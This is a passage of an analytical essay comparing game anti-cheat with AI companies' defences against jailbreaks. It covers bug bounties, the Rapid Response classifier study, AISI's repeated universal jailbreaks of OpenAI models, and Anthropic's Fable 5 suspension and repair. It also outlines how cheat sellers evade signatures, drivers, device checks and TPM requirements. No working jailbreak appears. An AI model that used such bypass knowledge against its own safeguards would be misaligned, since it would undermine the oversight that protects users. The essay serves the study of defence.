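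The scale also handles Pliny's claim rather oddly. Breadth refers to different attacks, so a technique gets no extra points for working on every company's models. If Anthropic counted Pliny as a trusted reporter, the technique would score zero for discoverability until it was published, then immediately get the maximum score. That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a company that waits for publication before treating a jailbreak as urgent loses its head start.

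### Paying people to report

Some people who can break a defence already work for the defenders. The game-hacking group secret club publishes research on anti-cheat. Its article *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020) discloses that many of the group's members are security consultants and that their clients include anti-cheat companies. The author had taken part in Riot's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Riot has also hired VanKuipers, an engineer on its anti-cheat team who previously spent more than a decade developing cheats.

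Riot's bounty program started in April 2013 with a few invited researchers. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had helped fix 75 bugs, for which Riot paid more than $100,000, an average of at least $1,300 each. Some of the bugs affected what players could see, so they might have been useful to cheaters. Riot Games' *Why we pay hackers to break us* explains that the company set its minimum reward at $250, when many similar programs paid as little as $50, to make the work worthwhile for the best hackers. There is no maximum reward. The program is private, but Riot Games' *Reporting A Security Vulnerability* offers invitations to people who report new and particularly severe problems. Riot tries to accommodate participants who don't want any public record that they have taken its money.

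In 2020, Riot added special bug bounties for Vanguard, the kernel-level anti-cheat introduced with *Valorant*. Digital Trends gives the range as $25,000 to $100,000. The top bounty is for a network attack that runs code in the kernel of a player's computer without any action by the player. EarlyGame's *Riot Games offers $100k bounty for LoL & Valorant hackers* lists up to $35,000 for an attack in which someone who already has access to the machine uses Vanguard to gain kernel privileges.

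These rewards mainly protect players from flaws in Vanguard itself. Hymes, Hillick and colleagues (2020), who ran security, privacy and anti-cheat work at Riot, announced them after players objected to giving a game company such deep access. Riot asked for reports of flaws that would endanger players' security and privacy. It did not offer $100,000 for a cheat such as an undetected aimbot, but the bounty may still remove some cheats, because a flaw that gives kernel privileges could help both thieves and cheat developers.

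AI companies have paid outsiders for bypasses. In 2024, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its safety classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, it opened a public demonstration with eight questions. Four people got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one.

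| Program | What earns a reward | Effort reported | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot's general bounty | Security flaws that could affect players | 75 bugs fixed in the early period | Almost $2 million over six years to 2020 |
| Riot's Vanguard bounty | Flaws that endanger players' security or privacy | Open to reports from April 2020 | Up to $100,000 per flaw |
| Anthropic's 2024 bounty | A universal jailbreak of the prototype | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 offered; nobody found a universal jailbreak |
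| Anthropic's 2025 demonstration | Getting through all eight questions | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 to four winners |

The two Anthropic results are not directly comparable. The prototype refused a great many harmless requests, which made it hard to break but impractical to sell. For the public demonstration, Anthropic made it less strict and used different questions. Still, the results give a rough idea of the effort a universal jailbreak took in early 2025, which was a few thousand hours of mostly unsuccessful work by a crowd, or a few days for one of the best people in it.

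The pay was low, at about $15 an hour if the $55,000 is spread over all the participants' time, and nearly all of them got nothing. Many probably took part for the challenge or the reputation, which a criminal buyer can't easily offer. OpenAI ran a similar contest for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten biology questions. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could not publish a winning technique.

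Google has paid much larger sums for AI-related security work, but mostly not for jailbreaks. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports 107 submissions and $566,000 in rewards from one event in Mexico City, which covered AI alongside Android and cloud services. Google set up a separate AI bounty in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks from it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, the platform Riot uses, where security researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks. The model won't help these researchers much with their other work, because Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers aim to block bug bounty hacking and other professional security testing until the company can better identify legitimate users. The classifiers do not cover game cheating.

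Reports can also come from people who aren't looking for a reward. In *League of Legends*, players filed at least one report for "third-party tools" in 4.5% of ranked games. Many of these reports were only about an opponent's or teammate's annoying choices. But mirageofpenguins found that some cheaters were very good at spotting other cheaters, and their reports led Riot to cheats it hadn't known about.

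### The defender's own search

AI companies can automate much of the search for jailbreaks, since a program can write prompts, send them to the model and check the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, measured in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, the search would have cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million. That is far more than the prizes in either of Anthropic's contests but small for a company of OpenAI's size.

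OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers, and it planned to keep the automated search running after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again.

In August 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models. GPT-Red learns by self-play reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through repeated contests and is rewarded for what works. It therefore doesn't depend on a fixed list of known attacks, and more computing power lets it discover new ones. Its main strength so far is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a target model reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user never asked for. OpenAI also tests GPT-Red as a user trying to override the rules set by the company running the service. In both tests, the attacker controls only one message.

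GPT-Red's results are thus mostly about planted instructions, a problem related to jailbreaking. A model that resists an instruction planted in a web page may still give in to a user who argues with it over twenty messages. OpenAI tests long conversations separately, using strategies from its own red team, the people or programs authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### Does finding bypasses first use them up?

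Suppose that a system has *N* possible bypasses, all equally easy to find, and the defender has found and fixed *k* of them. An attacker who keeps discovering bypasses at random will need, on average,

*N ÷ (N − k)*

discoveries to get one that still works. If there are 20 bypasses and the defender has fixed ten, the attacker's work doubles. If there are 10,000, fixing ten makes the attacker's work only 0.1% harder, and the defender has merely taken a sample.

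Real bypasses aren't equally easy to find, which helps the defender. Attackers and defenders both tend to find the easy ones first, so ten fixes may remove the ten easiest bypasses and leave attackers with harder ones. A fix can also stop a whole family of related attacks. But a new model or a game update can introduce new bypasses, and then the defender has to start searching again.

Duplicate reports are a better guide to how many jailbreaks are left to find than the number of GPU hours a company spends searching, because a long search could cover most of a small supply or very little of a huge one. If outsiders keep reporting jailbreaks the company has already found, there probably aren't many easy ones left. If nearly every report is new, the company has found only a small fraction of the jailbreaks that exist.

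Game companies that try to buy bypasses face another problem, because a cheat can keep bringing in money. A $35,000 bounty would have matched only about five months of Veteran Cheats' *Destiny 2* sales through Stripe, before costs. A developer who expects a bypass to last longer than that may prefer to sell it to players. Hiring someone like VanKuipers could do more than buying a single flaw, since it takes a skilled developer off the market, though a company can't hire every such developer.

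For AI models, the evidence is mixed. On a set of known prompt injection attacks involving search and other tools, OpenAI reports that scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. But Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's test of long jailbreak conversations, which was run without the classifiers and other outer safeguards. OpenAI cautions that this test is still changing. The result gives no sign that the enormous search made the model itself harder to jailbreak, although the search may have strengthened the safeguards around it.

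GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, which is better evidence that fixes can also block attacks a company hasn't found. Half of the prompts came from an unfamiliar attacker model, and even if every failure was in that half, Astra refused 83% of it. But the prompts targeted older models, and someone attacking Astra can keep adjusting a prompt until it works.

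## Patching one known bypass at a time

The most direct response to a bypass is to find out what it looks like and block it. The defender doesn't have to understand every possible attack, and a good patch can stop a known cheat or jailbreak the same day. But the attacker may only need to change how the bypass looks to get past the patch.

### How signature detection works

Game companies usually detect a known cheat by its signature, a fragment of the cheat that anti-cheat software can recognise. Once a company has a copy of the cheat, an analyst takes it apart and looks for something that no legitimate program contains.

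The simplest signature is a hash of the whole file, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Hashes are quick to compare and hardly ever match the wrong file, but a seller can defeat one by changing a single byte, which almost always produces a different hash. Analysts therefore prefer a sequence of bytes from the code that does the cheating, with gaps for any bytes that differ between computers.

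The sequence has to be long enough not to turn up by chance. If every byte value were equally likely, the expected number of accidental matches on one computer would be

*accidental matches = bytes searched ÷ 256ⁿ*

where *n* is the length of the signature in bytes. In 8 gigabytes of memory, a four-byte signature would match about twice on every honest player's computer. An eight-byte signature would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching anywhere on a million such computers. Real programs share a lot of code, so analysts need longer sequences than this and have to try them on ordinary software first.

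The company sends the finished signature to its players' computers, where the anti-cheat searches memory for it. Kernel-level anti-cheat can also scan for the signatures of known cheat drivers, as Collins and colleagues describe. Some anti-cheats also keep a list of properly signed drivers with known flaws, and block those drivers or prevent the game from starting while one is loaded.

Once customers start getting banned, the cheat's developer works out what the signature matched and rewrites that part to do the same job with different bytes. Some developers automate the rewriting and give each customer a slightly different copy. The company can then no longer detect every copy by buying one and matching its bytes, so the analyst has to find something that all the copies share. Even then, the developer only has to repair a cheat that already works, which usually takes much less effort than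 building a new one.

### PunkBuster, Valve Anti-Cheat and Warden

Even Balance released PunkBuster in 2000, at first for the shooter *Half-Life*. The program ran beside the game, searched the computer's memory for known cheats and automatically downloaded new cheat signatures. Publishers later built it into series such as *Battlefield* and *Call of Duty*.

In March 2008, attackers used PunkBuster's cheat signatures to get honest players banned. PunkBuster's search covered text that other programs were displaying, so the attackers posted fragments of known cheats in busy chat channels. The fragments ended up in the memory of everyone reading those channels, and PunkBuster banned players who had the chat open. PunkBuster's developer, Even Balance, confirmed the problem two days later. Longer signatures wouldn't have helped, because the attackers were causing the matches deliberately.

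Valve introduced Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) in 2002. In a February 2014 Reddit post, Valve co-founder Gabe Newell described one VAC patch in unusual detail. Some paid cheats contacted a server to confirm that the customer had paid. When VAC found signs of such a cheat, it looked for the server's name in the computer's record of recent internet lookups. Valve banned 570 players as a result. The check worked for 13 days, which Newell called "fairly typical", until the cheat sellers began to alter the lookup record on their customers' machines.

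Blizzard launched the anti-cheat program Warden for the online role-playing game *World of Warcraft* in 2005. The security researcher Greg Hoglund watched it run that year and found that it read the title of every open window, hashed it, and compared the hash with a list of forbidden ones. A program that searches for known cheats this way also has to read unrelated data. The titles included the addresses of websites Hoglund was visiting, so critics called Warden spyware.

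One of Warden's targets was Glider, a bot that played *World of Warcraft* unattended. The US appeals court judgment in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) describes what happened. Warden scanned the computer before letting a player connect, then checked the game's memory from time to time for patterns associated with known bots. Blizzard used Warden to ban most Glider users almost immediately. Glider's developer changed the program to avoid detection and began selling an "Elite" subscription, with extra protection, for $5 a month.

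A Glider license cost at most $25, so a year of Elite cost more than twice as much as the bot. Blizzard's detection had led to a recurring fee for staying hidden, but it had not ruined the business. By September 2008, the developer had sold about 120,000 licenses for $3.5 million.

### What two updates did to cheats for *The Finals*

Newell's 13 days measure how long one check lasted. The updates to *The Finals* in the Collins study show how long cheat sellers can take to recover from a patch.

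Half of the observed cheats went down within a day of hotfix 1.4.1, and five went offline for two to seven days after patch 1.5.0, whose notes mentioned anti-cheat improvements. Losing two days of a 30-day subscription raised the price per working day by 7%, and losing seven raised it by 30%, but neither loss would carry over to the next subscription.

Patch 1.5.0 also caused only part of the downtime. Cheats for *The Finals* were up 83.4% of the time on average. If the researchers followed all 17 cheats for the full 37 days, the cheats were down for a combined total of about 104 days, and the patch caused 10 to 35 of those days.

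Anti-cheat work may not have caused even those. Any game update can move the data that a cheat reads and so break the cheat, even if nobody at the company has looked at it. The hotfix seems to have taken down more cheats than the patch that advertised anti-cheat changes, though some cheats may still have been down when the patch arrived, leaving fewer to break. A careful seller may also withdraw a working cheat for a few days to check it is still safe.

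Repeated patching is more promising than a single patch. If the company keeps detecting each new version, the long-run uptime of a cheat is

*uptime = days until detection ÷ (days until detection + days to repair)*

A cheat that works for 13 days before each block and takes its seller two days to repair is usable 87% of the time. If repairs take seven days, it is usable 65% of the time. The game company can hold it at that level for years, but only by continuing to pay analysts to find each new version, because the seller's next version will stay usable if they stop.

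### How a company repairs a jailbreak

Every use of a jailbreak passes through the AI company's own computers, but the company has to keep the data to study it later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks, even though the policy hurts its dealings with customers.

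The company's staff first reproduce the jailbreak. They try it on various forbidden tasks to see how much it unlocks and whether the model's answers are still good. Then they collect or generate similar prompts and train a safety classifier, or the model itself, to block them. They also train on harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop the jailbreak too. Finally, they rerun the jailbreak in its original and altered forms and keep it for testing future models.

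OpenAI followed this process with the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on GPT-5.6. The jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could still complete 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%.

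That 0% is for an attack OpenAI already knew about. A patch is much more useful if it also stops versions of the attack that the company has never seen.

### The "Rapid Response" experiment

The best-known test of this is *Rapid Response* (November 2024). Peng, Michael and colleagues observed that attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release. They proposed that companies put less effort into building a defence that never fails and more into repairing defences quickly.

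The researchers protected three models of the time, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, with a classifier that checked each prompt before the model received it. They then attacked the models with six known jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful example. A language model summarised how the example worked and wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful requests, a step the researchers call proliferation. They trained the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary prompts from real ChatGPT users.

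After training on one example of each jailbreak strategy, the strongest defense cut the success rate of those strategies by 99.6%. It also cut the success rate of a variant of each strategy that the defender never saw, such as one that used a different cipher, by 93.6%.

The imitations accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers instead repeated the one example until the training set was the same size, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the familiar and unfamiliar strategies, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Writing more imitations helped more than using a more capable model to write them.

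Peng and colleagues also tried a defence much like a cheat signature. A language model wrote text patterns to match the observed jailbreaks, and the system blocked any prompt that fitted one. This cut the success of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but it weakened much more on the variants than the trained classifier did. A text pattern can stop matching once the wording changes. A classifier can learn what a group of prompts has in common, which is a good reason to expect jailbreak patches to stop more variants than cheat signatures do.

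The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it would refuse about as many prompts as before, so its success did not come from blocking more of everything. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The good result may be partly due to the training, since the classifier was trained on prompts from the same collection that the researchers used to test it.

The protection from a 93.6% reduction in successful attempts depends on why some still succeed, which the average doesn't show. If success is a matter of luck, an attacker needs about 16 attempts for every one needed before, and a program can make those in minutes unless the company notices and closes the account. If a few kinds of request always get through and the rest never do, repeating a blocked request won't help.

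The variants were also a weaker test than a real attacker would be. The researchers wrote them in advance, while a real attacker would try prompts against the new classifier and keep whatever worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might design jailbreaks around it. They also assumed that the company would notice successful jailbreaks afterwards, which it must do before it can train on them.

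### The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Its own teams, the US government, private companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

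Amazon then reported the vulnerabilities and the exploit demonstration that its researchers had obtained from Fable 5. According to WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, shared the findings with the White House.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

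The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable could return to general release.

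The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Amazon had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards at one point, and three days after release, officials would have struggled to judge what else the technique could bypass. Still, an export control was a strange response, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American attacker as for a foreign one.

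Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In tests over the next two weeks, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. These tests support Anthropic's view that this bypass gave attackers very little, but they can't show what else someone might have got from the model by developing the bypass further.

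Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It argued that because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, treating one as grounds for a recall would stop all the leading companies from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Some outside security researchers agreed with Anthropic's reading of the jailbreak, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up bug bounties at Microsoft. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that other cybersecurity professionals complained that Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 were blocking routine defensive work along with malicious requests. A stricter classifier would make the model worse for them.

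The repair was a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the information that occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

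The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. It had been offline for more than 18 of its first 22 days.

The new classifier did little to make this particular attack harder. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out, it targets the prompt and does not change the model's abilities. Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities, but the system now diverts the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and it could also write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker whose request is diverted may therefore get much the same answer.

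Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives in coding and debugging, but even a tiny increase matters for a model with so many users. If 100 million people each sent one harmless request a day, one extra false positive per 10,000 requests would interrupt 10,000 people a day.

Anthropic is now setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it plans to start deploying temporary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. Its draft severity scale is meant to help companies and governments agree on which jailbreaks need this immediate response.

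### Attackers who come back after each repair

The 99% figure covers the technique Amazon reported. To find out whether a patch makes the next jailbreak harder to find, someone has to attack the patched system again. AISI has done this repeatedly with OpenAI's models.

In 2025, while developing safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI had AISI attack prototype systems, strengthened them in response and had AISI try again. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August.

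AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Developing the jailbreak took six hours of expert work. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that it then made several updates to the safeguards. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI found that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks from other outside testers.

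AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, over several rounds. OpenAI confirms in its July 2026 system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before launch. AISI expects to find similar ones with further testing.

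These testers had help that a criminal wouldn't have. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the system that judged the model's answers, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal would see little more than whether the model answers, and would risk losing the account while experimenting, so the same search would probably take much longer.

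The rounds are also hard to compare. OpenAI estimates that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, so the testers faced a stricter system. They also had more practice at attacking it, which could have offset the stricter safeguards. Still, the testers found jailbreaks in the later rounds without needing days or weeks, which suggests that the earlier patches had not used up most of the easy ones.

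Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it against previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks. None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, and systematic variations of established attacks produced no successful exploits either. But when OpenAI searched for entirely new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and it had to patch those too.

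Four private red teams also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task. GPT-5.6 did worse against AISI. Patches can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse far more jailbreak prompts on its own than GPT-5.6 Sol did in the same cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol had barely improved on GPT-5.5 in that test.

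### Does patching raise the cost for good?

In games, a single patch usually doesn't make cheating harder for long. Cheat sellers got around Valve's check after 13 days, and all five cheats for *The Finals* were back within a week. Nothing suggests that either patch made the next version harder to build.

Years of patching can achieve more. Glider's customers faced a monthly charge for extra protection, a small but lasting increase in the cost of cheating. Continual patching also stops cheats that nobody maintains. A hobbyist may be happy to release a free cheat once, but people generally want to be paid for repairing one every two weeks.

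The tests on Astra suggest that a patched jailbreak tends to stay patched, as do close variants of it. A cheat seller can often revive an old cheat by rewriting the part that the signature matches, while a jailbreaker needs a prompt that a trained classifier doesn't flag as the same trick. But experts kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, which suggests that the patches alone did not produce a lasting increase in the time needed to find one.

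Jailbreaking has become harder in some cases. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. AISI compared whole models with all their safeguards, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from patches rather than from broader classifiers or better training.

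Patching helps against people who can't find a jailbreak themselves. In 2023, anyone could use public jailbreaks that had been online for months. If a company patches public jailbreaks promptly, these people have to find someone more skilled or give up.

Patching speed matters a great deal against skilled attackers. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes six hours of work by an expert who charges $200 an hour, or $1,200. If the company takes 30 days to detect and block it, the jailbreak costs the attacker $40 for each day it works. If the company takes one day, it costs $1,200 a day. Faster patching doesn't make the next jailbreak harder to find, but the attacker has to pay for a new one thirty times as often for as long as the company keeps up that pace.

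Peng and colleagues point out that this kind of defence suits some dangers much better than others. If a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, a patch the next day comes too late. If an attack needs 20 days of help from the model, one-day patching would force the attacker to find 20 jailbreaks, which would take 120 hours of expert work and possibly an account for each jailbreak. The attacker could avoid delays by finding several in advance, but would still need the same hours and accounts.

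## Moving the defence deeper

Patches mostly stop bypasses that the defender has already seen. To catch unfamiliar cheats, game companies gave their anti-cheat more privileges on the player's computer, then started it earlier, then required players to switch on security features in the hardware. Each step closed a whole route into the game, and cheat developers found another that was usually harder to use or more expensive.

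### Into the kernel

Until the mid-2000s, anti-cheat relied mainly on ordinary programs that tried to stop people from analysing the game as it ran. Cheats had the same privileges as these programs, so each could interfere with the other equally easily.

Kernel-level anti-cheat gave the defence an advantage. When another program requests access to the game's memory through Windows, the anti-cheat's driver can intercept the request and remove the permission to read or change that memory. Ordinary cheats couldn't run in the kernel without a signed driver.

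Cheaters first got around this by switching on Windows' test mode, which lets developers load drivers without the usual signature. Most kernel-level anti-cheats now refuse to run the game in test mode, according to Collins and colleagues.

Cheat developers also used other companies' drivers. Some cheats include a driver that has a genuine signature but contains a flaw that lets the cheat run code in the kernel. Anti-cheat companies responded with lists of flawed drivers to block. Criminals use the same method against corporate security software, and anti-cheat companies have kept up with it well. In their 2025 talk, Collins and colleagues picked four drivers that hackers had used in malware attacks, and several anti-cheats blocked all four.

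A block list is still a kind of signature, so it doesn't stop a driver that nobody has reported. But a cheat seller can't replace a blocked driver by rewriting a few bytes of the cheat. Somebody has to find another signed driver with a suitable flaw, and once that driver appears on a forum, anti-cheat companies can block it too.

Kernel access doesn't guarantee a strong defence, though. *Call of Duty: Warzone*'s anti-cheat, Ricochet, runs in the kernel but missed every kernel-based test that Collins and colleagues tried. *Overwatch 2* ranked sixth of the 11 games, two places above *Warzone*, even though its anti-cheat runs outside the kernel. That anti-cheat also banned accounts for simple attempts to insert code into the game. Cheats for the two games had almost the same average uptime, 73.8% for *Overwatch 2* and 72.4% for *Warzone*.

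Harsh punishments helped *Overwatch 2*'s ranking, but its cheats were also expensive. The researchers took this as a sign that kernel access isn't the only thing that matters. The prices may be high partly because cheat developers have to test their work on the real game, and in *Overwatch 2* they could lose an account and a phone number with every failed test.

### Starting with the computer

Most kernel-level anti-cheats load when the game starts. A cheat can therefore load first, do its work in the kernel and remove its driver before the anti-cheat starts. Riot closed this gap in 2020 with Vanguard, whose driver loads while Windows is starting and keeps running whether or not anyone is playing. If the driver didn't load at start-up, *Valorant* won't launch.

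Vanguard has two defences that don't depend on recognising a particular cheat. The first marks the areas of kernel memory where cheats usually put their code, so that the processor raises an error on any attempt to run code there. Vanguard catches the error and can examine the code responsible. The second hides valuable data, such as enemies' positions, in a separate map of the game's memory that only approved parts of the game can access. A cheat that reads the memory in the ordinary way gets no useful data.

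Some cheat developers responded by moving the cheat off the player's computer. Devices such as network cards can read a computer's memory without going through the processor, because this is faster. A cheat card does the same and passes the data to a second computer, which runs the cheat. Even a thorough search of the player's computer will therefore not find a cheat program.

Anti-cheat companies then began inspecting the devices themselves. Every card reports details such as its maker and serial number, and the anti-cheat disables any cheat card it recognises. The makers of cheat cards changed these details to imitate ordinary devices. According to Collins and colleagues, a card that poses as a network card now also has to behave like one when the computer communicates with it.

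The hardware is far more expensive than most software cheats. The setups that Riot mocked as "$6k" paperweights in May 2026 would have to work for 25 months to match the monthly price of the most expensive public subscription, which is $240. If Riot blocks the card after three months, its owner has paid $2,000 a month. A buyer also has to install the card and usually needs a second computer.

### Secure Boot and *Battlefield 6*

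In August 2025, the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) announced that its shooter *Battlefield 6* would require Secure Boot on PCs. Secure Boot checks the signatures of the software that loads before Windows, so that a cheat can't start first and hide from everything that loads later. EA's *SECURE BOOT INFORMATION* (2025) explains that the requirement gives the company features it can use against cheats. According to Windows Report's *EA Confirms Secure Boot Mandatory for Playing Battlefield 6 on PC*, PCs must also have an active TPM 2.0, a security chip that can provide evidence of how the computer started.

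Cheaters still appeared in the game's public test that month. AntiCheatWard, in *Battlefield 6 Update*, replied for EA's anti-cheat team that Secure Boot was meant as another barrier, not a "silver bullet", and that it made other evidence more reliable. For example, Secure Boot should prevent certain flawed drivers from loading. If the computer reports that Secure Boot is on while one of those drivers is running, something is wrong, even if the cheat is previously unknown.

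EA judges its anti-cheat by the match infection rate, the percentage of matches affected by at least one cheater. The rate counts suspected cheaters as well as proven ones. Writing about *Battlefield 6*, EA community manager EA_Leeuw explains that the company prefers this measure to counting bans because a ban comes after the cheater has already ruined a match.

| Date | Matches affected | Situation |
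|---|---|---|
| Start of public test, August 2025 | 6.9% | Secure Boot adoption at 62.5% |
| End of public test | About 2% | Secure Boot adoption at 92.5% |
| Week after launch, October 2025 | About 2% | Secure Boot compulsory |
| End of December 2025 | 3.09% | Holiday period |
| May 11, 2026 | 5.61% | New detections ready but switched off |
| May 19, 2026 | 3.14% | New detections on for a week |
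| End of May 2026 | 5.09% | Most cheat developers faking TPM compliance |
| Mid-July 2026, new definition | 5.74% | TPM exceptions still in place |
| August 25, 2026, new definition | 2.89% | Three days before strict TPM enforcement |
| End of September 2026, new definition | 3.41% | Strict TPM enforcement in place |

The most revealing episode began on May 12, 2026, when EA introduced ranked play and switched on several new detections it had saved up. They worked well for a week. Then, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), most cheat developers began to fake compliance with the TPM requirement, which got them around some of the new features. By the end of the month, about four-fifths of the drop in the infection rate had been reversed.

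Cheaters could still get around EA's new detections by faking TPM compliance. EA already knew about this technique but had tolerated it because some motherboards implemented the chip's features badly, and a strict check would have locked out honest players.

EA worked with the motherboard makers, warned the affected players and began strict enforcement on August 28. The infection rate had already fallen by then. *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74% Before Ending at 4.76%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that it reached 5.74% in mid-July. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that it was down to 2.89% on August 25 and back up to 3.24% by the end of the month. Enforcement can't have caused the earlier fall, unless the warnings led some cheaters to give up early. In September the rate stayed between 3.27% and 3.64%, and EA credited further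 new detections with keeping it stable.

EA also changed the definition of the rate in August. It had noticed that players kept reporting unusually skilled opponents, especially helicopter pilots and vehicle crews, so it now leaves out people who are reported for a long time without triggering any other signal. This change lowers the rate, but the September figure was still well above the 2% at launch, so cheating had become more common, or at least EA suspected more of it. Ranked play, which gives people more reason to cheat, probably contributed.

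EA's count of cheat sellers is more encouraging. EA was tracking 190 cheat programs, devices and sellers soon after launch, and 111 in September 2026. The later figure covers only active ones, so part of the drop may come from the way EA counted. Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*, adds that 107 of the 111 had suffered detection notices, failures or downtime. That number could include sellers that had only a brief outage, and many of the sellers' customers were evidently still playing.

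Secure Boot is also only part of EA's defence. *Battlefield 2042* adopted EA's anti-cheat software, Javelin, without requiring Secure Boot, and its infection rate reportedly halved (Overclock3D, *EA mandates Secure Boot for Battlefield 6 alongside Javelin Anticheat*). *Apex Legends* replaced Easy Anti-Cheat with Javelin in late September 2026, and two months later it was reportedly banning 51% more cheaters than before (Kicevski, 2026, *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*). Easy Anti-Cheat and Javelin both run in the kernel, so greater depth doesn't explain the difference. The extra bans could also come from a stricter policy or an increase in cheating.

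The next step down is the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. Windows can use one to check the code in its own kernel. *Battlefield 6* has listed these features as requirements since launch, but EA hasn't enforced them. It may require them only from suspicious players, or only in ranked matches and tournaments. That would exempt most honest players, much as OpenAI reserves its strictest refusals for accounts it considers higher risk.

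### What depth costs players

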